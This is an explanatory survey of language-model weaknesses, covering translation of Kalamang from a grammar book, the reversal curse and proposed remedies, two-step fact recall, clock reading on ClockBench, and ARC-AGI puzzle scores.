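The test attracted a lot of attention because it suggested that a model could learn a language by reading about it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) doubted this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person who took it could have learned from it along the way. In Google's version, the same person rated the translations, including their own, without being fluent in the language.

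Aycock and colleagues objected mainly that the earlier studies had not separated the book's two kinds of material. The explanations describe rules, for instance that the ending *=at* marks the object of a verb. The examples are whole sentences with translations, such as one in which a dog (*bal*) eats a fish (*sor=at*). They split the book into these two parts and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of letters and words each shared with a correct translation.

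| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| A few examples chosen for each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

(The last column counts words and punctuation marks.) The examples alone produced the entire gain in translation into English and 19.8 of the 23.4 points gained in translation into Kalamang. About 800 words of well-chosen examples scored higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and came within a point of it for translation into English.

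The explanations alone still doubled the scores, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Scores rose linearly with the share of test words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond that. With 100 test sentences, they could have missed a small effect. They also tested only a cheaper version of Gemini and a small Llama model, so the finding may not hold for the reasoning models of 2026.

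Two further experiments support their view. A translation model with 1.3 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for about an hour on the book's example sentences, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. In Guarani, a South American language that Gemini could already translate a little, adding a grammar book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2, and adding only the book's explanations lowered it to 19.3.

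Grammatical information did help with grammatical tasks. When Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged, it did best when given the examples and a summary of the language's features, such as word order.

### Teaching models to use a dictionary and a grammar

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) later studied whether models can learn to make better use of such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, they trained small models to translate eleven languages and varieties. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. In one version, the models learned to imitate correct translations. In the other, the models wrote out their reasoning and were rewarded according to how close their translation came to the correct one.

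The researchers then tested the models on five languages that were not part of this training. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Language | Before training | After imitation | After training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 26 | 29 | 35 |
| Dinka | 16 | 5 | 23 |
| Wolof | 15 | 5 | 23 |
| Guarani | 17 | 6 | 27 |
| Kachin | 18 | 1 | 27 |

Imitation worked better on the languages in the training set but ruined performance on four of the five new ones. Training by reward taught the model something more general about how to use the materials it was given. The scores are still low, and because they ignore word order, they aren't comparable with those of Aycock and colleagues. They also don't show which materials the model learned to use. Šnajdr and colleagues cite a study of Manchu in which dictionaries helped and grammar did not, and another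 in which models learned something from grammatical descriptions of invented languages.

### Which languages are catching up

Burkert and colleagues found that models translate languages with little training text less well, but that this gap is shrinking with each generation. Changes to models' vocabularies have also improved their performance in the larger Indian languages. In many languages with tens of millions of speakers, models' remaining weaknesses are likely to be in local knowledge and grammar rather than in answering general questions.

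The gap remains wide for languages in which developers can find little text on the web. The software Common Crawl uses to label pages recognizes only 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, reports that 67 volunteers have helped it add more than 4,700 addresses of pages in languages other than English.

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to Aycock and colleagues, but their results suggest that collecting translated sentences would improve translation more. Kalamang has about 3,300 translated sentences, at least as many as thousands of other languages have.

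## Recalling a fact in the reverse direction

A model can fail to recall a fact it has read many times if every text gave the fact in the same order. For example, a model may have read only sentences that name Valentina Tereshkova first and then call her the first woman in space. It can then answer who Tereshkova was, but not who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. It differs from the holes caused by rare facts and rare languages because more text in the same order doesn't help.

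### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data, so they had GPT-4 make up people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They split these people into three groups of 30. The training sentences always gave the name before the description for the first group, and the description before the name for the second. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact was written in 30 different ways per order.

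The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer this often, in percent:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent score is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description rather than just a name. In the reverse order, picking one of the group's 30 names at random would have scored 3.3 percent.

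A model could score zero even if training had made the right name more likely, but not likely enough to come first. To check this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random other name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the average log probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. Across four model sizes with three runs each, none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. The right name was slightly less likely in eleven of them, but this probably means little because the runs shared the same 30 people.

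Neither changing the training settings nor switching to a Llama model fixed the failure. With 100 people per group and 100 wordings per fact, the smallest GPT-3 model reached 99.9 percent on names in the trained order but still scored zero in reverse. The failure also occurs in tasks that don't involve names. Llama models learned to answer questions with over 80 percent accuracy from instructions that gave the question before the answer, but accuracy stayed below 7 percent when the instructions gave the answer first.

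In a test with real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named 79 percent of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it for a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The second question covered only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

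This test is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and post-training may have taught the model to avoid answering questions about private individuals. Llama models without such post-training showed the same asymmetry, so post-training is a less likely explanation. The name of a celebrity's mother is also a rare string, and a model may have trouble with any question that starts from it.

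Models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. When the prompt contained the sentence about an invented person, along with three solved examples, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed it 97 to 100 percent of the time. The models can therefore apply the rule that "A is B" implies "B is A", but they don't apply it to facts learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues later found the same contrast with a newer model. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail so completely.

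### Why training on one order does not teach the other

The next-token objective explains much of this. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Training on it makes the model more likely to predict "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". The model also has to predict "Tom Cruise", but only from whatever came before it, which may be nothing. It never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Adding information about the son to the model's representation of the mother would help with later questions, but it would not lower the loss on this sentence.

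Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of this for very small models. Their sentences have three tokens, an entity, a relation and another entity. In the one-layer transformer they study, the prediction depends on a table of scores Y, with a row for each entity the model may read and a column for each token that may follow:

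P(y | x) = exp(Y(x, y)) / Σ exp(Y(x, z))

The sum runs over all tokens z in the vocabulary. A training step on "A → B" changes row A as follows:

change in Y(A, B) = step size × (1 − P(B | A))

change in Y(A, y) = −step size × P(y | A), for every other token y

With a vocabulary of four tokens, scores that all start at zero, and a step size of 1, each token starts with a probability of 25 percent. One step raises Y(A, B) to 0.75 and lowers the other scores in row A to −0.25, so the probability of B after A rises to 48 percent. Row B still contains only zeros, so the probability of A after B stays at 25 percent.

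With enough training, the probability in the trained direction approaches 100 percent, while the probability in the reverse direction never rises above chance. This holds even if the training data contain many other pairs in both orders, because those pairs have their own rows. Zhu and colleagues then trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. On those 60, the model did no better than guessing in the order it hadn't seen. They point out that a loss that trained both directions at once would wrongly teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

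The proof is about a table in which every row can change independently. In a large network, the same weights take part in many predictions, so a general rule of reversal could in principle carry over from one fact to another. The proof explains why ordinary training doesn't push a model towards the reverse fact, but it doesn't rule out a network learning the rule.

### One person with two representations

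Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions under which ordinary transformers learn to recall facts in the reverse direction. They gave every entity and relation its own embedding, so the model never had to recognize a name. The training data contained all facts about one set of entities in both directions and each fact about a second set in only one direction. When tested on the missing directions, the models had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's place in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

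The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0 percent, regardless of the model's depth.

Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to the binding problem, cognitive science's term for how a brain or a network joins scattered information into one concept. When a person is the subject of a sentence, the model's lower layers build a representation from the tokens of the name. When the same person is the answer, the upper layers build a representation that leads to those tokens. Ordinary training does not make the two representations match, so the model may be unable to use one to recall a fact it learned with the other.

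A second difficulty is that similar names interfere with each other. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and α and β the lists of internal activations that their names produce. If a training step involves both people, then

change in a = −step size × (|α|² × slope for a + (α · β) × slope for b)

Suppose two people share a first name, and their activations are α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1). Then |α|² is 2 and α · β is 1, so learning about the second person changes the model's representation of the first person half as strongly as learning about the first person does. If the names had no activations in common, α · β would be zero and the two would not interfere.

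To test both ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the internal representation of the answer instead of its tokens, which encourages the two representations to match. It learned to reverse many of the facts, but it did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared each name. Making the model wider helped only a little, while replacing the part that recognizes names with a memory layer, which keeps different names apart, helped a lot. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so the mismatch between the two representations seems to be the main obstacle.

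This account goes further than the proof by Zhu and colleagues because it explains when reversal works as well as when it fails. But it conflicts with one of their results, in which a 24-layer model that also had single-token entities failed at reversal. That model was trained on only 140 reversible pairs, while Wang and Sun used thousands of entities and 3 million training steps, so it may not have had enough examples to learn the rule. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their remedy is far from practical. They had to know in advance where in the network the concepts are, and every name in their data belonged to exactly one person.

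### Training on reversed text

The obvious remedy is to train on the fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated this by training on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise". The name has to stay in its normal order, or the model learns to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In an artificial task with names made of five code words, reversing the order of all the words gave 2 percent accuracy, while keeping the names whole gave 100 percent.

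The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on facts about invented celebrities, then tested it on those facts in the reverse order from the original sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Also reversed, names kept whole | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Also reversed, in random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

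Keeping names whole doesn't help with descriptions, because the reversal still scrambles their words. Random segments are often long enough to keep much of a description intact.

Gains in pretraining were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. Given a parent's name and ten attempts, the ordinary model could name the celebrity 3.9 percent of the time. A model that read half as much text, but in both directions, could do so 10.4 percent of the time. Most names were kept whole in only a small part of its reversed text. These models were small and did badly in the forward direction too, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work at full scale. On standard tests, the model trained with random segments averaged 48.8 percent, compared with 49.4 for the ordinary model and 47.5 for an ordinary model that read the smaller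 amount of text once. Reversed text is therefore more attractive to a developer short of text than to one short of computing power.

Training on reversed text also leaves gaps. In a test with artificial biographies, a model trained this way could name 99 percent of people from six details about them but almost nobody from a birth date alone. The name came after all the details in the reversed biographies, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together.

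### Models that fill in blanks

Some models learn by filling in missing words, which lets them use the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, one such model, reached about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Fine-tuning Llama in a similar way raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

Masked diffusion models take this further. They are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps. The usual explanation for their advantage at reverse recall is that hiding A in "A is B" forces the model to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete, because the model has practised filling a blank before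 B, but the reverse question has the blank after B.

They explain the other half with a one-layer model, in which B adds the following amount to the score of A at the blank:

contribution = attention from the blank to B × strength of the link from B to A

The attention depends on where the two tokens stand, but the strength of the link does not. Training on "blank is B" strengthens the link, and "B is blank" can then use the same link, provided the blank still pays enough attention to B. If this is right, the result should depend on how the model keeps track of positions. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in sequences of ten tokens, always in the same order, and got these accuracies in percent:

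| Method of encoding positions | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the position to each token's representation | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| Rotates the values used for attention (RoPE, common in current models) | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjusts attention by distance only (ALiBi) | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Little carries over with the first method because it makes the link depend on the position, while nearly everything carries over with the third, which leaves the link unchanged and changes attention in a simple way. With RoPE, reverse accuracy ranged from 34 to 56 percent across sequence lengths, compared with zero for a left-to-right model. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts about parents and children in one order. The probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose steadily but stayed below that for the trained order.

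### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

Most remedies change the order of the text or the way the model learns. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences that are true by definition to ordinary training data. They paired real names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When the training data included only the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, the model could almost never name Bob's wife. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, but adding "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeating the original fact six times raised accuracy to about 50 percent.

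In this explanation, the model treats "Alice's husband" as a person whose name is Bob and whose wife is Alice. It also learns that Bob's name is Bob. Because "Alice's husband" and Bob have the same name, the model infers that Bob's wife is also Alice.

The method is fragile. Early in training, the model learns to copy the name in the question and answers that Bob's wife is Bob, and this tendency competes with the right answer throughout training. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were single-token numbers but 10 percent for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's view that recognizing names is part of the difficulty. Accuracy also varied between 12 and 55 percent depending on weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights.

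Ma and colleagues describe this as breaking the curse without training on the reverse direction, which is true in the sense that the training data contains no request for the name of Bob's wife. But the added sentences make Alice the right answer to a question about a wife, and other evidence suggests that this matters.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested reverse recall with two kinds of training that hide words. One used BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. The other used Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, which reads from left to right but was shown each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4 percent of the reverse questions correctly and Gemma answered 45.0 percent. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that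 the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to zero, both on these facts and on two other sets. A model apparently has to be trained to produce an entity before it can give that entity as an answer.

They also looked at whether a successful model stores the fact once or twice. If it stored the fact once and read it in either direction, its internal states for the two directions should be close together, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two facts that were not reverses of each other. For Gemma, these could be entirely unrelated facts, while for BERT they were mainly other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction separately, though their classifier could detect only linear patterns and might have missed a more complicated connection.

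If they are right, these remedies fill the hole one fact at a time instead of teaching the model to reverse facts in general. Changing a fact in one direction could then also leave the other direction intact, as happened in an earlier fact-editing study that Berglund and colleagues cite.

### Joining two stored facts

A related hole appears when a question needs two facts. To say where the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born, a model has to recall that the director is Daphne Barrington and then recall Barrington's birthplace. A model that reasons visibly can write down her name and then use it to recall the birthplace, but a model that answers without visible reasoning has to do both steps inside the network before it produces the first word of its answer.

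The proof by Zhu and colleagues also covers this case. Training on "A → B" raises the score in row A, column B, and training on "B → C" raises the score in row B, column C. Neither raises the score in row A, column C, so the model can learn both facts almost perfectly and still do no better than guessing when asked to go straight from A to C. The result applies to facts from separate texts. If one training text contains both steps, a model may learn the connection directly.

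Real models have many layers and do better than this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Biran and others and by Balesni and others, in which models often failed to combine facts they had stored correctly. But *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) cites the same study by Biran and others, along with one by Yang and others, as evidence that standard models can do some of this reasoning internally. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a mechanism from earlier work in which the lower layers find the intermediate answer and pass it to the upper layers, which take the second step.

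Zhang and colleagues studied when this breaks down. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts and divided the facts into two sets. The model learned every fact by itself, but it practised two-step questions only with facts from the first set. It then had to answer new two-step questions:

| First fact practised in two-step questions | Second fact practised in two-step questions | Result |
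|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The outcome depended only on the second fact. By the fifth layer, the model had usually found the intermediate answer, so the upper layers had to supply the second fact. But when the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output, so the second fact was stored in the lower layers instead of the upper ones, where the model needed it.

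Two experiments support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, supplied as internal representations, without any two-step questions. Performance on the failing combinations improved substantially. They also built a model whose top four layers use the same weights as its bottom four, so that facts from the lower layers are available again for the second step. This model learned all four combinations. Writing out the reasoning has a similar effect because the intermediate answer re-enters the network at the bottom.

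Putting the facts in the prompt lets models reverse them, but it doesn't always let them combine two facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a few sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann" and had them complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. With three possible years, guessing would score 33.3 percent. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not do this reliably without visible reasoning. The best transformers scored about 50 percent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

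These models had only been through pretraining, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. The frontier models of 2026 can take several steps internally, since GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers almost perfectly without visible reasoning. They can probably often combine two familiar facts as well. It is less clear how reliably they combine obscure ones, because multiplication uses a procedure that a model can practise on endless examples, while a rare fact may never have appeared in a two-step question.

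### How current models get around the curse

The direct evidence on reversal comes from GPT-3, GPT-4 and small models, so it is weak evidence of how often the best current models fail. The closest evidence on current models comes from Calderon and colleagues, who asked about each fact in both directions. The reversal curse may explain some of the cases where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded a fact but could not recall it without reasoning, but a model could also fail this way in the forward direction.

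For well-known facts, the training data usually removes the problem. A page about Tereshkova may give her name first in one sentence and her achievement first in the next. Suppose one mention in ten puts a fact in the less common order, and that mentions are independent. A fact with 3 mentions has a 73 percent chance of never appearing in that order, compared with 0.5 percent for a fact with 50 mentions. The real chances are higher because web pages copy each other, and one reversed mention may not be enough for a model to learn from. Even so, the curse should mostly affect obscure facts and facts that people nearly always state from the same side, such as who a celebrity's parents are. Developers can reduce it further by rewriting their training text, but only if the new versions change the order. Berglund and colleagues used 30 wordings that all kept the same order, which made no difference.

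Web search removes most of what remains of this limit. A query for Mary Lee Pfeiffer leads to pages about her son, Tom Cruise, and with such a page in its context, even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse the fact. Relying on the reversal curse to stop a chatbot from identifying a person by their family therefore means relying on the chatbot having no web access.

A model without search can still reason its way around the reversal curse by using the direction it has learned. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can list famous actors and recall the mother of each until one fits. This works if the question narrows down the candidates, but works badly if thousands of people could be the answer. When Golovneva and colleagues tested GPT-4 in March 2024, it could give the line that follows one line of the American national anthem, but it gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O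 say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". A model can avoid this error without guessing by writing out the verse from the beginning and reading off the line above.

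## Reading clocks and other tasks people find easy

The holes described so far all involve text. Models also fail at tasks that people do by looking or by knowing how everyday things work. These failures seem especially strange because people do these tasks with almost no effort.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Programmers found it fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving perception and movement for so long that the brain has large, highly refined areas for both, and people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought"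 and believed it seems hard only because humans have not mastered it yet. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes these passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and doubts both the observation and the explanation.

Language models may also fail at easy things because people rarely write down what everyone can see or already knows, such as the letters in "strawberry". Few captions, for example, give the time on a clock in the background of a photo. If this is the reason, the age of a skill matters less than how often people put it into words. Clocks fit this explanation better than Moravec's, since mechanical clocks are only a few centuries old and children have to be taught to read them. But reading a clock also involves judging the direction of a line, which is a much older ability.

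### ClockBench

To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart and work out where each one points. Measured clockwise from the 12, the angles at h hours and m minutes are

hour hand = 30 × h + m/2 degrees

minute hand = 6 × m degrees

At 2:35, a clock's hour hand is at 77.5 degrees and its minute hand is at 210. A model that mixes up the hands reads 210 degrees as seven o'clock and 77.5 degrees as about 13 minutes, so it answers 7:13. A careful reader could notice the mistake, because at 7:13 the hour hand should be a little past the 7, not exactly on it.

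The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench, a clock-reading test that Alek Safar released in September 2025. Safar made 180 clocks, five in each of 36 designs that differ in their numerals, orientation, hour marks and backgrounds. For each clock, a model has to read the time, add or subtract some time, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to other time zones. It also has to say whether the clock shows a possible time, and 37 of the clocks don't. The permitted error depends on the clock and is larger if there is only an hour hand.

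Five people read 89.1 percent of the clocks correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eleven models, read 13.3 percent correctly. GPT-5 read 8.4 percent correctly, and Grok 4, which declared 63.3 percent of the clocks invalid, read 0.7 percent correctly. The median error was three minutes for people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. A random guess would also have a median error of three hours, because it is equally likely to be any distance from the correct time between zero and six hours on a 12-hour dial.

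Unusual designs lowered accuracy, which was 3.2 percent on clocks with Roman numerals. It was higher on clocks with only an hour hand, at 23.6 percent, partly because the permitted error was larger. When a model read the time correctly, it almost always answered the other three questions correctly too. The models could do the arithmetic but had difficulty reading the time from the picture.

Scores have risen a lot since then. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, GPT-5.4 led in March 2026 with 50.6 percent, although Claude Opus 4.6, another leading model at the time, scored only 8.9 percent. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7 percent by mid-September, compared with 90.7 percent for people.

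Part of the rise comes from a change in scoring. On a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9 percent, compared with 13.3 at launch. The launch scores match whole numbers of clocks out of 143, the number that show possible times, while the later scores match whole numbers out of all 180, so the later scores probably include credit for spotting impossible times. If so, 66.7 percent means 120 clocks. Even if GPT-5.6 caught all 37 impossible times, it still read 83 of the other 143 clocks correctly, or 58 percent, so most of the rise comes from better clock reading.

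Reasoning did not help at first. On the same leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4 percent, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4. A model counting letters can write out the spelling and count from that, but a model reading a clock can reason only from what it has already taken from the picture, including any mistake about the position of a hand. This pattern isn't permanent, since GPT-5.4 got its 50.6 percent at a high reasoning setting.

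### Why models misread clocks

One possible cause is the image encoder, the part of the model that converts a picture into numbers. Encoders commonly cut the picture into small squares, often about 14 pixels wide, and turn each square into a list of values. On a clock 200 pixels across, the tip of a minute hand 80 pixels long moves only about 8 pixels per minute, or roughly half a square. An encoder trained mainly to recognize what is in a picture may lose such a small difference, because recognition rarely depends on it.

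This could explain errors of a few minutes, but the models in ClockBench were typically off by hours. The tip of a 50-pixel hour hand moves 26 pixels per hour, or nearly two squares. Errors of this size more likely come from confusing the hands or misjudging where they point. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post that mainly tested Anthropic's models, found that the models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels and badly when it stopped short of them, as an hour hand usually does. The encoder must have kept the position well enough when the tip reached the labels, so the trouble seems to be in extending the line to the numeral. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* also points to problems with finding the hands and judging their angles. In that 2025 study, removing the second hand did not help.

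The other possible cause is that models see too few clocks showing different times in their training pictures, as Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*. Watch advertisements have used 10:10 for decades, and image generators often draw that time too. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, had 52 generators draw three clocks per picture without giving a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures. When the prompt asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current generators got all three right in 34 percent of the pictures. Describing the position of the hands in words didn't help (30 percent), but attaching a drawing of the correct dials raised the success rate to 75 percent. Two of OpenAI's newest generators drew every requested time correctly from text alone.

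Generators are different systems from the models that read clocks, and Cazzaniga's experiment doesn't establish where the habit comes from, but it makes a shortage of other times in the training pictures plausible. Tests of training on more varied clocks have had mixed results. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) reports that most training sets with public contents had no clock-reading examples. Molmo, a family of open models trained on such examples, read photos of real clocks much better than the other general models did, though still worse than a specialized clock reader. But when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial clocks, the models improved on familiar designs and still failed on real photos, distorted dials and thinner hands. Models that confused the two hands also became worse at judging their direction. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty lies mainly in combining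 several visual cues, and less in the training data. Molmo's results are evidence against that ranking, since they show that training on the right examples can carry over to real clocks.

A similar experiment with drawing suggests that varied pictures are sometimes not enough. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, fine-tuned an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on clocks from the whole 12-hour cycle. With the time given as ordinary text, both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position in fewer than 1 percent of the pictures, as before the training. The researchers then gave the generator each angle θ directly, as the pair

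(sin θ, cos θ)

This pair has nearly the same values at 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are almost the same direction but far apart as plain numbers. Accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on who or what read the clocks. In this generator, at least, the obstacle was converting the words into an angle.

The same study also gives some indication of how well newer models read clocks. Its image generator drew clocks showing 48 quarter-hour times, such as 3:15, and 48 other times. When a specialized clock reader judged the images, the generator's accuracy was about 78 percent on both sets. When GPT-5.6 judged them, it was 71.8 percent on the quarter hours and 50.7 percent on the other times, and with Claude Opus 5 it was 63.1 and 46.7 percent. The large models probably misread many of the other times. They may be biased towards round times, but other times also take finer vision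 to read, and these results don't show which causes the errors.

Later models seem able to read ordinary clocks. Cazzaniga had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 report where the hands pointed in the generated pictures, without telling them the requested times. The two models' readings fell into the same class, such as "correct" or "10:10", for 96 percent of the dials. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because both models could make the same mistake and many of the dials did show 10:10. Still, two models that read clocks as badly as those of 2025 would be unlikely to agree so often.

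Illingworth argues that the gap shrank because clock-reading questions have right answers and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like. That is plausible, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.6 was trained on such examples. Developers should be able to close the gaps on other tasks with these two properties just as easily, once they care about them.

### Abstract puzzles

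Progress on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI series followed a different pattern. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The table gives notable scores in percent.

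| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | |
| December 2024 | o3, with high compute | 87.5 | | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | | 84.6 | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | | 62.7 or 99.9 |

The early scores come from a statement quoted in Willison (2024), in which Chollet called the result of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a "step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. Nine months later, the best model read only 13.3 percent of the clocks in ClockBench correctly. Testers usually give language models the puzzle grids as rows of numbers, so the models don't have to interpret a picture. This probably helped them do so much better on the puzzles than on clocks.

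The third version remained difficult for models for only a few months. GPT-5.5's score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the July scores are from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two set-ups, which *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and the model scored 99.9 percent. With reasoning set to "none", the scores were 35.2 and 96.7 percent. Much of the apparent inability to play the games was therefore difficulty in keeping track of them from one request to the next.

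Before the launch, the designers expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even if models eventually finished the games. They had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. This is a demanding comparison because the median excludes people who failed the level. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of general intelligence. But the designers chose these tasks because people could do them and models couldn't, and their forecast of what would stay difficult was wrong within the year.

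### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about washing a car went viral. The user says the car wash is 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one answer explaining that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than the walk.

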